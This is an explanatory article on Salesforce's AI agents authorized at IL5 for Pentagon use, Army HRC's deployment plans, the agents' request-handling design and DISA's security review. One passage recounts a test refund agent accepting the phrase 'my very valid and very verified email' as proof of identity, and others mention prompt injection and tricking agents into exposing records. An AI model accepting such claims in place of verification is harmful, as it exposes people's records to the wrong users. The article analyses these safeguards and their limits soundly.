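# Salesforce AI agents for administrative work at the Pentagon

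## What was announced in August 2026

In August 2026 the American software company Salesforce announced that the US Defense Department had authorized its AI agents to work with sensitive but unclassified government data. It said the first part of the department to use them would be Army Human Resources Command (HRC), which handles soldiers' assignments, promotions, records and benefits questions. The agents would answer routine questions, summarize case files and do similar office work for HRC.

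Salesforce issued two press releases on August 5. *Missionforce National Security Unveils IL5-Authorized AI Agents and Apps* (Salesforce, 2026) announced that the company's agent products had been authorized at Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Pentagon's highest security level for cloud services that hold unclassified data. *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce to Deliver 24/7 AI-Powered Support* (Salesforce, 2026) named a customer. In neither release did Salesforce report that an agent was already at work anywhere in the department. Two days later Military Times, a news site for service members, combined the two announcements in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026). The article's opening sentence attributed the news of the approval to Salesforce, but its headline did not. By August 19 the claims had become stronger. *Pentagon Approves Salesforce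 AI Agents for Sensitive Unclassified Missions* (Allen, 2026), a commentary for the trade site Cloud Wars, described the agents as moving from advising the Pentagon to carrying out tasks on their own.

### Salesforce, its agents and its brand names

Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management software, which keeps a shared record of who contacted an organization, what they wanted, what happened next and who still owes them an answer. Stock Analysis' *Salesforce, Inc. (CRM)* (2025) lists the software's usual commercial uses, including following up sales leads, issuing quotes and invoices, and customer support. The support features carry over fairly directly to an Army personnel office, where the callers are soldiers instead of customers and many of their problems take days to settle.

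Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) put Salesforce's revenue at $11.6 billion for the three months to October 31. Kendall Collins, who runs the company's government business, told reporters that the US government is its biggest single customer, according to DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD*.

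An AI agent here means software in which a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) chooses and carries out steps, such as looking up a record or opening a case, instead of only answering in text. If a soldier asks why an award is missing from a personnel file, a plain chatbot can explain how to get the file corrected. An agent with the right permissions could look at the file, confirm that the award is missing and open a case. Salesforce gave a longer example from logistics, in which a piece of deployed equipment signals that a component has failed. The agent compares readiness logs with supply inventories, finds that the local depot is short of the part and starts a purchase order, which a human then reviews.

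The two are harder to tell apart than the marketing suggests. Collins told DefenseScoop that the company runs agents that "ride alongside and assist" people as well as agents that act independently. Much of the work planned for HRC, especially answering routine questions, looks much like what a chatbot with access to the right documents can do. It matters which kind of agent an office has bought, because a wrong answer and a wrong change to a record do different kinds of damage.

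Agentforce is Salesforce's brand for this technology. Agentforce 360, introduced in late 2025, is the full commercial product line. It includes tools for building and running agents, a data layer called Data 360 that connects to records where they are already stored, and Tableau Next analytics software. A component called Agentforce Public Sector supplies ready-made templates for government work. None of this is unusual in the industry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, lists Agentforce as a candidate alongside rival products from ServiceNow, Oracle and Workday.

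Missionforce is both Salesforce's national security business unit and a product portfolio, Collins said at the launch, as reported in Washington Technology's *Salesforce launches new business unit for national security customers* (2025). Collins listed its main areas as personnel support from recruitment to retirement, logistics and supply chains, and analytics. The Defense Department buys a platform called Missionforce National Security. Salesforce's *A closer look at Missionforce National Security* describes products built for restricted government networks, including networks with no outside connection. The August authorization made Agentforce 360 available inside that platform.

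The names Missionforce and Agentforce are easy to mix up. Military Times described Missionforce as the authorized variant of Agentforce. Missionforce had been on the market since September 2025, before Salesforce won the $5.6 billion contract in January 2026 that Military Times said was for building it. According to Salesforce (2026), the contract sets terms under which the Army and the wider department can order the company's products, and the $5.6 billion is a ceiling that the government does not have to reach.

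### Which of the uses are administrative

Salesforce says the agents will answer routine inquiries for HRC at any hour, summarize case histories, find policy and career information in approved Army sources, and help send cases to the right desk. Complex matters, including benefits and other sensitive decisions, can still go to HRC's specialists, who keep the authority to decide.

The authorization release covered a much wider range of uses. One, similar to the HRC work, is helping military families with the paperwork of a move to a new posting, and with housing, childcare, healthcare and schooling. This is clearly administrative work, but Salesforce also wrote of agents "fast-tracking applications", which suggests that they would act on applications as well as explain them.

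In recruiting, the agents would do office work such as writing to potential recruits, but they would also analyze applicants' files and flag problems with security clearance or readiness. Those flags can affect whether someone gets into the armed forces. In logistics, the purchase order in the company's example commits money once a person approves it, so what the agent selects for that person to review can affect spending.

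Salesforce also proposed that commanders and analysts use the software to ask questions in ordinary language about material ranging "from sensor feeds to field logs" and get back analyses and recommendations. This is the use furthest from administration. Because it supports military decisions, the Military Times headline about "admin tasks" fits what HRC has signed up for but is too narrow for what the authorization permits. There is little evidence that the software does this sort of work well. In its guide to the platform, Salesforce reports that analysts cut the time they spent preparing briefings by 80%, with 99% accuracy, and a footnote attributes the information to the company's commercial division.

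Salesforce did not name a customer for the family, recruiting, logistics or command uses. Both releases end with a notice that they may refer to features still in development.

### Authorized, ordered, in use, projected

The August coverage could easily mislead readers into believing that agents were already handling soldiers' cases. Sorting the claims by how far along they are clears up much of the confusion. *Authorized* means that the department permits a product to run on a certain class of data, whether or not anyone uses it. *Ordered* means that an organization has committed to getting the product. *In use* means that people do real work with it. *Projected* covers estimates, as well as uses that a company has described without naming a user.

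| Claim in the August releases and reports | Stage |
|---|---|
| Agentforce 360 may handle sensitive unclassified data at IL5 | Authorized |
| HRC has selected the agents and will be the first to deploy them | Ordered |
| HRC runs its cases on the Digital Front Door, a Salesforce system to which the agents will be added | In use, without the agents |
| An Air Force squadron manages its vehicle fleet on Missionforce | In use, with AI uses still under study |
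| HRC saves $6 million a year | Projected, and not from the agents |
| Agents hold 55 million conversations a month | Projected |
| Agents summarize more than 1,500 cases a day | Projected |
| Agents help with family moves, recruiting, logistics and commanders' queries | Authorized, with the uses themselves projected |

Salesforce's headline about HRC suggests the agents were already in use, but the text of the release and two trade reports describe deployment as still to come. The headline uses the word "Deploys", while in the text Salesforce wrote that the command "has selected" the platform and "will be the first" to deploy the agents. DefenseScoop called HRC the first part of the department "contracted" to deploy them, and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that it "plans to use" them.

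Salesforce projected $6 million in annual savings from the Digital Front Door alone, through less manual processing, better case routing and the retirement of old systems, "before a single Agentforce agent is deployed to production". That wording is the clearest evidence on timing, and it implies that no agent was in live service on August 5. Military Times nonetheless credited the savings to the agents. If the release is right, HRC could expect those savings without them. Salesforce has published no separate estimate of what the agents would save.

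Accounts also differ on whether the 55 million conversations are a projection or the current load. The release gives the figure as a projection of how much the agents would handle "at full scale". MeriTalk quoted Collins as telling reporters the week before that HRC "is managing 55 million conversations per month", and DefenseScoop likewise reported the figure as the company's estimate of the command's current load. The release is probably more reliable, since companies tend to check a release more closely than an executive's remarks at a briefing.

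The Air Force was already using Missionforce, including products with "Agentforce" in their names, but by Salesforce's own account it was not using AI agents. Stassis (2026), in *Salesforce security platform tapped to manage Air Force global vehicle fleet*, reported in July that the 441st Vehicle Support Chain Operations Squadron was using Missionforce to manage more than 84,000 vehicles, and Military Times mentioned the squadron again in August as an earlier application of the technology. According to Salesforce's *U.S. Air Force Leverages Missionforce to Modernize Sustainment and Operations* (2026), the squadron's Agentforce products gather vehicle data in one place, predict when vehicles will need replacing and let staff build their own applications. The squadron was still "exploring" AI that would enter data, check vehicle identification numbers or predict maintenance from sensors.

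Salesforce had already described the HRC plan in its January release on the Army contract. It wrote then that HRC was deploying a system to give 3,000 employees and soldiers an AI support agent, and that 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and family members would get self-service agents for their questions. The August news repeated that plan and added permission to run it on sensitive data. That is a real step, because the department requires such permission for data like personnel records. It also means that deployment was still in the future six months after Salesforce had described it in the present tense.

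### Who has confirmed it

Nearly all the public information about the August news comes from Salesforce. The DefenseScoop and MeriTalk articles drew on a briefing that Salesforce executives gave to a small group of reporters in the week before the releases. Both quoted Collins, and DefenseScoop also quoted Bill Pessin, a senior vice president at Missionforce, and Allan Day, a retired major general who is now a Salesforce vice president. Military Times relied on the releases. Its only outside source was Ryan Von, a writer for Salesforce Ben, a publication about the company's products. Von had reviewed the commercial version and found that it did best on routine, keyword-based requests and struggled with more complex ones. None of the three outlets quoted a Defense Department official.

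This is no great reason to doubt the authorization, because a company would be reckless to invent one from its largest customer, which could quickly deny it. There is more reason to doubt the schedule, the savings and the volume of conversations, because an optimistic seller can be wrong about them without anyone having to issue a correction.

As of early December 2026, neither the Army nor the Defense Department appears to have made its own public statement about the agents. The Army has discussed earlier work with Salesforce. In MeriTalk's *US Army Leverages AI to Transform Military HR Services*, which predates the August news, Major General Hope Rampy, HRC's commanding general, described rebuilding the command's call center with Salesforce so that staff could trace a request through the whole organization. Rampy also expected HRC's website to have an AI chatbot. *HRC Unveils Modernized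 Website to Improve Soldier Experience* (Sherwood, 2026), an article on the Army's site from when the new website opened in January, describes the website's navigation and the soldier feedback that shaped it but does not mention Salesforce or AI agents.

There is also no public report that the agents have gone live. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Deployment*, an analyst note from August, treated them as "pre-production" and listed the start of live service among the things to watch. On September 17, Salesforce presented a partnership with OpenAI and new Missionforce agents for field work and back-office operations. It described much of this in the future tense and did not mention HRC. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Launches Missionforce Foundry for Secure Government AI* (2026) reported on December 1 that the company had introduced a platform on which agencies can build and run their own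 agents.

Nobody has published a launch date for the Salesforce agents. By contrast, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported on August 31 that the department had that day opened a version of ChatGPT for work with sensitive unclassified information on GenAI.mil, its own portal to commercial AI models. HRC could be testing the Salesforce agents with a few analysts without announcing it, and such a trial might well go unreported for months, but a round-the-clock service open to 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and relatives would be much harder to miss.

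## How a Salesforce agent handles a request

Suppose the soldier with the missing award writes to HRC at eleven at night to ask why the award is not on a promotion record. Salesforce's technical documentation is detailed enough to trace how the system would handle that message. The example is only illustrative, because neither HRC nor Salesforce has published the command's configuration, and the documentation describes the commercial product, which may differ from the version inside Missionforce.

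Customers build an Agentforce agent from subagents, actions and instructions. A subagent (called a "topic" until April 2026) covers one kind of job, such as questions about awards. An action is a single task set up in advance, such as looking up a record or opening a case. Instructions are ordinary sentences that tell the language model how to use the actions. A program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine runs the agent. According to Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product at Salesforce, the model reasons about the request, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats these steps until it has finished.

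### Who is asking

The system first has to establish who the soldier is and what the agent may see. An agent for employees is logged in as the person it is helping, so a manager and a subordinate can use the same agent and see different data. An agent for the public has its own account. The permissions on that account determine what the agent can do (Salesforce, 2025).

The soldier would probably be talking to the second kind, since soldiers are HRC's customers here, not its staff. This kind requires a more careful setup. The agent's account needs access to the records of everyone it might serve, so something else has to confine it to the record of the soldier who is asking. In the guide's tutorial, which follows a fictional medical device company, the reader gives the agent's account the role of chief executive and removes a filter that restricts case work to verified users. These shortcuts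 are harmless in a demonstration, but an office that copied them for personnel records would risk exposing those records to the wrong people.

Letting the model verify identity is also risky. Phil Mui, who leads Agentforce's software engineering, gives an example from 2025 in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*. A Salesforce engineer testing an early refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund.

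Salesforce addressed this by taking the decision away from the model. A separate program checks the person's identity and records the result in a variable that the model cannot set. Sensitive actions stay unavailable until that variable shows that the check succeeded. If HRC put its agent behind an Army login, the login could verify the person's identity before the conversation began.

### Matching the question to a subject

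Next, a model picks the subagent whose name and description best fit the message. It does not yet have the subagents' detailed instructions, so a vague description can send a question to the wrong subagent even if the rest of the setup is good. The soldier's message mentions a promotion, a record and an award, and HRC's agent might well have a subagent for each. Kharrat and van Leuken advise builders to keep to about ten subagents with clearly different descriptions, and to spell out in-house abbreviations that a model may not recognize, which could take a while in the Army because it uses so many.

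If no other subagent fits, the engine uses a hidden one called "Off Topic", which has no actions, so a question about football results should never set off a search of personnel files. The engine chooses again with every new message because people change the subject. This sorting does not need a very capable model. Mui reported that Salesforce uses fairly small models trained for the purpose, and that many of these decisions take about 50 milliseconds.

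### Retrieving the rules and the record

The agent now needs the Army's rules on awards and the soldier's record. It finds the rules through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches an approved library for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text that goes to the model. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Builders can filter the search. Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* gives the example of a bank's assistant that retrieves only mortgage documents when a customer asks about a mortgage. HRC could similarly filter out the rules for officers when the agent answers an enlisted soldier.

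The record itself comes from a database, which Salesforce reads through "zero copy" access. Data 360 queries the system that already holds the record and gets back only the result. Many organizations instead copy their data into a central store, which gives them a second copy to protect and keep up to date. Salesforce said in August that data would never be "copied, moved, or duplicated outside its secure boundary".

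That promise mainly covers storage. The prompt still has to include the details of the soldier's awards, or the model could not answer. Salesforce says its contracts with outside model providers forbid them to keep what they receive or train on it. But for agents, it has switched off data masking, which hides sensitive details before a prompt reaches the model. It says masking "often obscures the very details AI agents need". This is reasonable, since an agent can hardly check a soldier's file with the identifying details blacked out, but it makes it more important to get the permissions and filters right.

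### Choosing an action

The engine then sends the model the conversation, the subagent's instructions and a list of available actions. Commercial customers can choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic for this step, though the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic's models. The model can run an action, ask the soldier for more detail or answer directly.

The agent can use only the actions it has been given. If HRC gave it actions for looking up awards, searching policy and opening a correction case, but none for editing a personnel file, no wording of a request would get it to add a medal to the file. This limit is probably the strongest protection in the design, and it depends on which actions HRC leaves out.

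After each action, the model uses the result to choose the next one. In an example from Kharrat and van Leuken, a customer asks about the warranty on a watch. The agent looks up the order, finds that the customer bought two watches and asks which one the question is about. With the soldier's request, the agent might similarly look up the awards on file, confirm that the medal is missing, find a rule that corrections need a copy of the award order, ask for the copy and open a case. The loop stops when the model classifies the request as complete, when no remaining action fits, or when the engine reaches its limit on calls to the model.

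### Checking the reply and handing over

Salesforce's software scans prompts and responses for toxic language. Before sending a reply, the engine also runs a "grounding check" to confirm that the answer is based on what the actions returned, follows the instructions and stays within the subagent's scope. Salesforce's guide for software architects lists grounding among the tasks that use a language model, so this check can itself be wrong. It also has no obvious way to detect that a policy in the library is out of date, so a reply that accurately repeated a superseded regulation could pass. Citations help a little, because the soldier can open the source and check the date. Testing is needed to establish how well such checks work in practice, including against prompt injection (planted text that an agent mistakes for instructions).

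If the soldier asks for a person, or the conversation becomes complex or sensitive, the agent tries to hand the conversation to a staff member. A fixed routing program checks whether anyone is on duty and, if so, transfers the conversation with its history. Salesforce also suggests setting up a summary for whoever takes over.

At eleven at night, there may be nobody to take over from the agent. In the setup Salesforce describes, the agent then continues the conversation itself, and it attempts a handover only once per session. It can open a case for the morning only if the builder has given it that action. The tutorial includes that action and an instruction to tell the user if the case could not be created. The soldier would then get an explanation and a case number that night, but would have to wait for one of HRC's specialists to make the correction.

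The system can keep a detailed log of all this. One setting stores prompts, responses, toxicity scores and user ratings, and another records the session turn by turn. According to the 2025 guide, administrators have to switch both on, and Salesforce's current guide still lists the audit trail as optional. With both on, a reviewer could see that the agent looked up the soldier's awards and then opened a case. It is harder to tell from a log why the model chose those steps. Salesforce warns that "the agent decided" is "not a defensible answer in a compliance review".

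### Why Salesforce fixes more of the steps in advance

In the older version of Agentforce, a model made all of these choices each time, so the agent could handle the same request differently on different days. It could also lose track of what a person had already done and ask for it again. A new version, generally available since February 2026, lets builders write part of the agent's behavior as code in a language called Agent Script.

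Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* illustrates this with a late parcel. The script looks up the delivery date, checks whether the parcel is late and, if it is, adds a line to the prompt telling the model to apologize. The model receives nothing until these steps are finished. In the soldier's case, a script could fetch the list of awards, compare it with the medal the soldier named and add the result to the prompt, so that the model would only have to word the reply.

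A script also enforces a rule much more reliably than a prompt does. Salesforce calls a written instruction to "always run" an action "a suggestion", because the model may not follow it. A script can instead remove an action from the model's list until certain conditions hold. In the company's bank transfer example, the transfer action stays off the list until the account details, transfer limit and balance have all passed their checks.

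Scripts can also have bugs. Code placed before the model's turn runs again after every action, so a command there to open a case could open several cases for one soldier. Code placed after the model's turn does not run if the agent is set to show an action's result directly to the user. Salesforce documents both problems, which are ordinary programming errors that a tester can reproduce, unlike a model's occasional mistakes.

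Salesforce and the press have described the reasons for this change differently. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, a summary of that report, quoted Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." (LLMs are large language models.)

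Salesforce objected to the idea that it had lost trust in LLMs. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models were "a remarkable technology" but not sufficient by themselves. He said their reasoning could become inconsistent as workflows grew more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay".

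The two accounts are closer than the argument makes them seem, and Salesforce's engineers had already said much the same in public. In *Agentforce’s Agent Graph* (October 2025), Mui described an agent that helps a home builder's customers fill in an inquiry form. If someone asked about the weather in Austin, the agent could fail to return to the form. Companies responded by adding more and more instructions to the prompt, which Mui called "doom-prompting", but their agents never became consistent. Thattai told TechTarget that the more complicated the instructions became, the less the engine could remember.

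Those complaints are about the models of 2025, and today's are considerably better. But some of the case for fixed steps would hold even with a much better model, because an office that has to show it treated two soldiers alike needs a procedure it can point to. Mui was still arguing for fixed steps in July 2026. Mui's test is how much judgment each step can tolerate. Determining whether the system has verified someone's identity should involve none, while asking politely for a missing document can involve plenty.

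### The Policy Engine

The Missionforce Policy Engine, which Salesforce announced in September 2026, applies the same idea to policies. An OpenAI model turns an approved policy document into rules in code and writes test cases to check that the rules behave as expected. People review and approve the output before deployment. A conventional rules program then applies the rules, so the same facts produce the same result each time.

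Salesforce's example is a state Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance. When a family's income changes, the system reassesses a child's eligibility and within minutes determines coverage and records how it reached the result. Nothing so far connects the product to HRC, but the soldier's question helps show what it would change.

A rule might count an award toward promotion only if the paperwork arrived before a cutoff date. Suppose a soldier's unit sent the order in time, but a clerk filed it a week late. A model that rereads the rule for each question might take "arrived" to mean "sent" for one soldier and "filed" for another in the same position, and give them different answers. With the Policy Engine, the model would interpret the rule once, a reviewer could settle what "arrived" means, and every later soldier in that position would get the same answer.

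A mistake the reviewer misses would also affect every soldier who comes later. The test cases may not catch it, because a model that misreads the policy may build the same error into both the rules and the tests. Reviewers would do well to add their own cases, preferably old ones whose correct outcome they already know. Rules in code are also poorly suited to phrases like "exceptional circumstances", which the drafters may have left vague on purpose. Someone has to regenerate and approve the rules whenever the policy changes, while an agent that searches a library can use a new regulation as soon as it is added.

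Approved rules still look like the better choice for questions with a definite answer that affects someone's pay or promotion. A model that reads the regulation each time is good enough for explaining it in plain English, as long as the soldier can see the source.

### Where a person can step in

The approval in the Policy Engine applies to the rules, not to each decision made with them. In the Medicaid example, Salesforce does not mention anyone reviewing the child's case before the system determines coverage. Knowing that a human is involved is therefore of little use without knowing at which step.

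When an agent assists a member of staff, that person takes the final step. An HRC analyst could open the soldier's case, read a summary, correct a draft reply and send it. According to Salesforce's guide to agents for employees (2025), such an agent runs with the permissions of the logged-in user, so it should not show the analyst anything they could not otherwise see. Some of this work may not need an agent. Salesforce recommends summarizing a case with a prompt template, which makes a single request to a model and cannot decide or do anything further.

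An agent that acts alone sends the reply or opens the case without staff involvement. Staff can limit it beforehand and review its work afterwards, but nobody at HRC has to see the exchange as it happens. The soldier may then be the only person who can catch a wrong answer on the spot, but is asking because the rules are unclear. The two kinds of agent can differ by only one approval step, like the human review of the purchase order in Salesforce's logistics example.

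The table follows the soldier's request through a setup of the kind Salesforce recommends, with scripts for the sensitive steps.

| Step | What decides it | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Fixed settings and code | Administrators set access in advance |
| Choice of subagent | Usually a model | The soldier can rephrase the question |
| Search for policy | Software ranks passages within fixed filters | Staff choose and update the documents |
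| Choice of action | A model, from the actions available | Builders can remove an action or make it conditional |
| Opening a case | Usually fixed code | Builders can require approval first |
| Wording and checking the reply | A model | A staff member can edit it if the agent only assists |
| Handover | A model or rule starts it, fixed routing completes it | A specialist takes over, if one is on duty |
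| Log | Automatic, once switched on | Reviewers can trace errors afterwards |

Before launch, staff can also run test questions in batches of up to 100. After launch, Salesforce's analytics can score parts of conversations from 1 to 5 for how well the agent met the request, and reviewers can start with the lowest scores. This review would happen after a soldier had already received a wrong answer, but it could lead someone at HRC to correct the answer and fix the cause.

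## The security authorization and the exclusion of Anthropic's models

Before an agent can look up a soldier's awards, the Defense Department has to accept the security risk of giving it access to those records. For commercial cloud software, the department makes this decision in two steps. First, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, decides whether a product is secure enough to hold a certain class of data. Then an official in the organization that wants to use the product decides whether to accept the risk for that organization's work. Salesforce's August news was about the first step.

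The rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA updates the guide periodically, so the version it applied to Salesforce may differ in detail from the January 2025 edition.

### What data each Impact Level covers

An Impact Level reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm its exposure, corruption or loss could do. The guide has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

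| Level | Data it covers | Starting point for the security review |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and other unclassified data whose exposure would do limited harm | FedRAMP Moderate, a civilian standard |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law or policy says the government must protect | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus defense requirements |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus defense requirements |
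| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret | FedRAMP High, plus requirements for classified data |

The guide has no IL7, which DefenseScoop also mentioned as a level for top secret material. Other policies cover everything above Secret.

HRC may not have needed IL5 to use agents on personnel records, because DISA also allows CUI at IL4. IL5 is for CUI that needs stronger protection, either in its owner's judgment or under a law or regulation. An official responsible for the data chooses the level. Some kinds of CUI need a further assessment before they can go into an IL4 service, and DISA cites privacy as an example of why. This requirement might well apply to files with medical and family details, but the Army has not published how it classified HRC's data.

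National security systems are government systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Federal law generally excludes routine personnel and payroll software, so this part of the authorization probably matters less to HRC than to the commanders and analysts Salesforce hopes to sell to.

### What IL5 adds to FedRAMP High

Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An accredited outside assessor checks a cloud service against a standard list of security requirements, called controls, such as logging who entered a server room. FedRAMP High is the strictest of these lists. For IL5, DISA starts with that list and adds controls from the government's rules for national security systems, plus others for particular kinds of data.

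Many of the other additions concern where the service runs, who runs it and what it connects to. The data must stay under US jurisdiction. The service must run in a cloud reserved for the federal government, on hardware physically separate from that of non-federal customers, including state and local governments. Separation by software is enough between federal customers. DISA also reviews whether the people who manage the service meet its citizenship and residency rules, and whether users can log in with the department's digital certificates.

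One requirement is that the service keep working if the department cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict. DISA also checks that an intruder who got into the service from the internet could not use the service's private link to reach the department's unclassified network.

At every level, the department keeps ownership of its data. A provider may use the data only as its contract allows and may not mine it for other purposes. The guide applies the same requirements to a provider's subcontractors, which supports Salesforce's assurance that outside model companies cannot keep or train on the data they receive.

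IL5 requires a high level of protection against data exposure and unauthorized changes, but not for availability, meaning whether the service is up when people need it. DISA assesses availability only against the FedRAMP list, and a poor result cannot block authorization. If HRC wants its agents to answer soldiers at any hour, the contract has to require it.

### Who grants it, and what the Army still has to approve

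To seek authorization from DISA, a company needs a part of the Defense Department to sponsor its product. An accredited assessor then tests the product, reusing any earlier civilian review. DISA's own assessors check the assessor's report and estimate the remaining risk. DISA's authorizing official then signs a provisional authorization on behalf of the department's chief information officer.

The provisional authorization applies to a specific service, not to the company that sells it, so Salesforce's own software had to pass even though it could inherit many controls from Amazon, which supplies the underlying servers. Salesforce has not named its sponsor, and its release refers only to "IL5 authorization". This is presumably DISA's provisional authorization, because the guide requires one for any cloud service offered across the department.

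"Provisional" means that DISA has accepted only part of the risk and left the rest to whoever uses the product, not that the product is on trial. DISA's slides, *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025), describe monthly monitoring and a yearly assessment of each authorized service. The agency can revoke an authorization if a provider stops meeting the requirements, though it calls this an extreme measure.

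The second approval is the authority to operate. To grant it, an official responsible for HRC's systems has to study DISA's findings, add an assessment of HRC's own setup and accept the remaining risk. HRC would inherit most of the controls because it is buying finished software. It would be responsible mainly for user accounts, any extra limits on access, and its policies for using the product.

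HRC controls the agent's permissions and actions. If it gave its public-facing agent too much access, DISA's review of the product would not catch the mistake, because the mistake would be in HRC's part of the system.

DISA can issue one authority to operate that every component may rely on if it and the department's chief information officer designate a product as a service for the whole department. Salesforce has not reported getting one for Agentforce. HRC could also be adding the agents to an existing authority for the Digital Front Door, the Salesforce system that already handles its cases, but neither the Army nor Salesforce has published an authority to operate that covers the agents.

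News reports tend not to distinguish between the two approvals. DefenseScoop, for example, wrote that Agentforce 360 was "officially authorized to operate" at IL5, which readers could easily take to mean that HRC had nothing left to approve.

### What the August authorization covers

According to Salesforce, the authorization covers Agentforce 360, including the agents, the Data 360 data layer and the Tableau Next analytics software. All of it runs on GovCloud, an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that only US personnel operate. The products may handle both kinds of data allowed at IL5.

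A footnote excludes Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, whose government version is authorized only at IL4. The exclusion matters more if HRC has placed its case files at IL5 rather than IL4, because an analyst could not then paste an agent's case summary into Slack to ask a colleague about it.

The IL5 authorization also does not cover classified work, so Military Times and other outlets correctly limited their reports to unclassified data. In the same release, Salesforce described new tools with which intelligence agencies could build agents on unclassified systems and then move them to a top secret network.

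### Whether the review tests the agents

Before granting IL4 or IL5 authorization, DISA's official must consider a list of matters beyond the security controls, including data center locations, network connections, staff and defenses against attacks from the internet. The list does not include how often the software answers correctly. The guide has sections on penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and on email, encryption keys and the disposal of old disks, but none on AI.

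It does call for high "integrity", which in computer security means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data. An agent could read a soldier's correct and well-protected record, misunderstand the Army's rule on awards and wrongly tell the soldier that nothing is missing. The system would still have kept its integrity in this sense, because no one tampered with anything.

Some of the controls would still limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves. Access limits apply to software accounts as well as to people, and logs help investigators trace what an agent did. A good penetration tester might also try to trick the agent into revealing someone else's record. DISA warns that its list of considerations may be incomplete, so it could have asked Salesforce for AI tests that the guide does not mention. Neither DISA nor Salesforce has published the assessment.

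In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, an unnamed Pentagon official said that the agents on GenAI.mil, which have their own IL5 authorization, had thereby been shown to meet "rigorous security controls" for the department's information. The official also said that the department was extending "proven security and governance models" to AI, and that this ensured it deployed agents in keeping with its commitment to security and "mission assurance", roughly the ability to keep doing its job.

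The guide supports the first of those claims. IL5 requires an outside assessor, a second check by DISA and continued monitoring, and its rules on location and staffing are stricter than most businesses would set for themselves. The guide offers much less support for the claim about mission assurance. Methods for protecting a database were not designed to test whether a language model will misread a regulation, and an agent that regularly misread them would be a problem for the mission even if its servers were secure.

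Another official in the article, Robert Malpass, the department's deputy chief digital and AI officer for intelligence, credited a test and evaluation team with working out how to judge the safety and reliability of work that incorporates AI. That team might do the kind of testing needed here, which is separate from the IL5 review. There is no public report that it has tested Salesforce's agents.

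### The switch for Anthropic's models

Salesforce apparently also had to attest to the Pentagon that AI models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, were disabled. Its executives suggested at the briefing before the August releases that this was necessary to obtain IL5, according to DefenseScoop. The article paraphrases the executives on this point rather than quoting them, and the department has not confirmed the requirement.

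The account is believable because on March 6 the department's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. The deadline fell at the start of September, four weeks after Salesforce announced the authorization. It would have been odd for DISA to approve a product in August if the department would soon have to remove Anthropic's models from it.

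The condition probably came from that order, not from IL5 itself. DISA's security requirements include an assessment of supply chain risk, and the attestation (a company's formal statement that something is true) may have been part of that assessment. It is not known whether DISA also independently checked that the models were off.

Executives told DefenseScoop that the software has a switch to make Anthropic's models available again if the department changed its position. Salesforce can offer this because its engine can send the same prompt to different companies' models. But a new model may follow the same instructions differently, so HRC would need to repeat its tests before relying on it. Adding an outside company's model would presumably also have to go through the guide's process for reviewing changes to an authorized service.

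### Which models the agents use

Salesforce has not published which models the IL5 version uses, and its August release does not name any. The executives called the platform "model-agnostic", meaning it can work with models from various companies.

DISA, at least, should know, because its guide requires companies to disclose the cloud services they use from subcontractors. If one of those services has no authorization of its own, DISA assesses it along with the main product. So if Salesforce sends prompts to another company's model service, that service should have been part of the review.

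Salesforce announced a partnership with OpenAI on September 17. Salesforce says OpenAI's most advanced models "will integrate" with its public sector software inside its government cloud, through Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several companies. Staff will also be able to retrieve data and start Missionforce tasks from ChatGPT.

However, the announcement described a plan and did not mention IL5. It came six weeks after the authorization, which suggests that OpenAI's newest models were not yet available by this route in August. An older OpenAI model could already have been available. Google is another candidate, since Kendall Collins, who runs Missionforce, named it alongside Amazon as a main infrastructure partner. Salesforce also has small models of its own for sorting requests, but any choice among these possibilities would be a guess.

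In the September release, Salesforce also said it planned to bring models from the chipmaker Nvidia into Missionforce, where customers could train them on their own data. It said its partners' models were of US origin, which would rule out the Chinese models that many companies run on their own servers.

Knowing which model the agents use would help outsiders judge them, because evidence about the commercial version may come from a different model. Claude is prominent in the commercial version. Salesforce (2025) announced in October that companies in regulated industries could use Claude in Agentforce, and named the security firm CrowdStrike and RBC Wealth Management as users. Salesforce (2026) announced a wider partnership with Anthropic, called Claudeforce, on August 26, three weeks after the IL5 news.

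PPC Land's *Salesforce puts 37 prebuilt sales skills inside Claude for pilot customers* noted that the new announcement described Claude as a "default". In April, Salesforce's tool for developers had offered a choice between Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5, and the company did not say it had withdrawn this choice. The Pentagon is thus getting the product without a model that Salesforce recommends to banks and other businesses with sensitive data. Other companies' models may do HRC's work as well, but a bank's results with Claude are weak evidence that they will.

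### The dispute behind the exclusion

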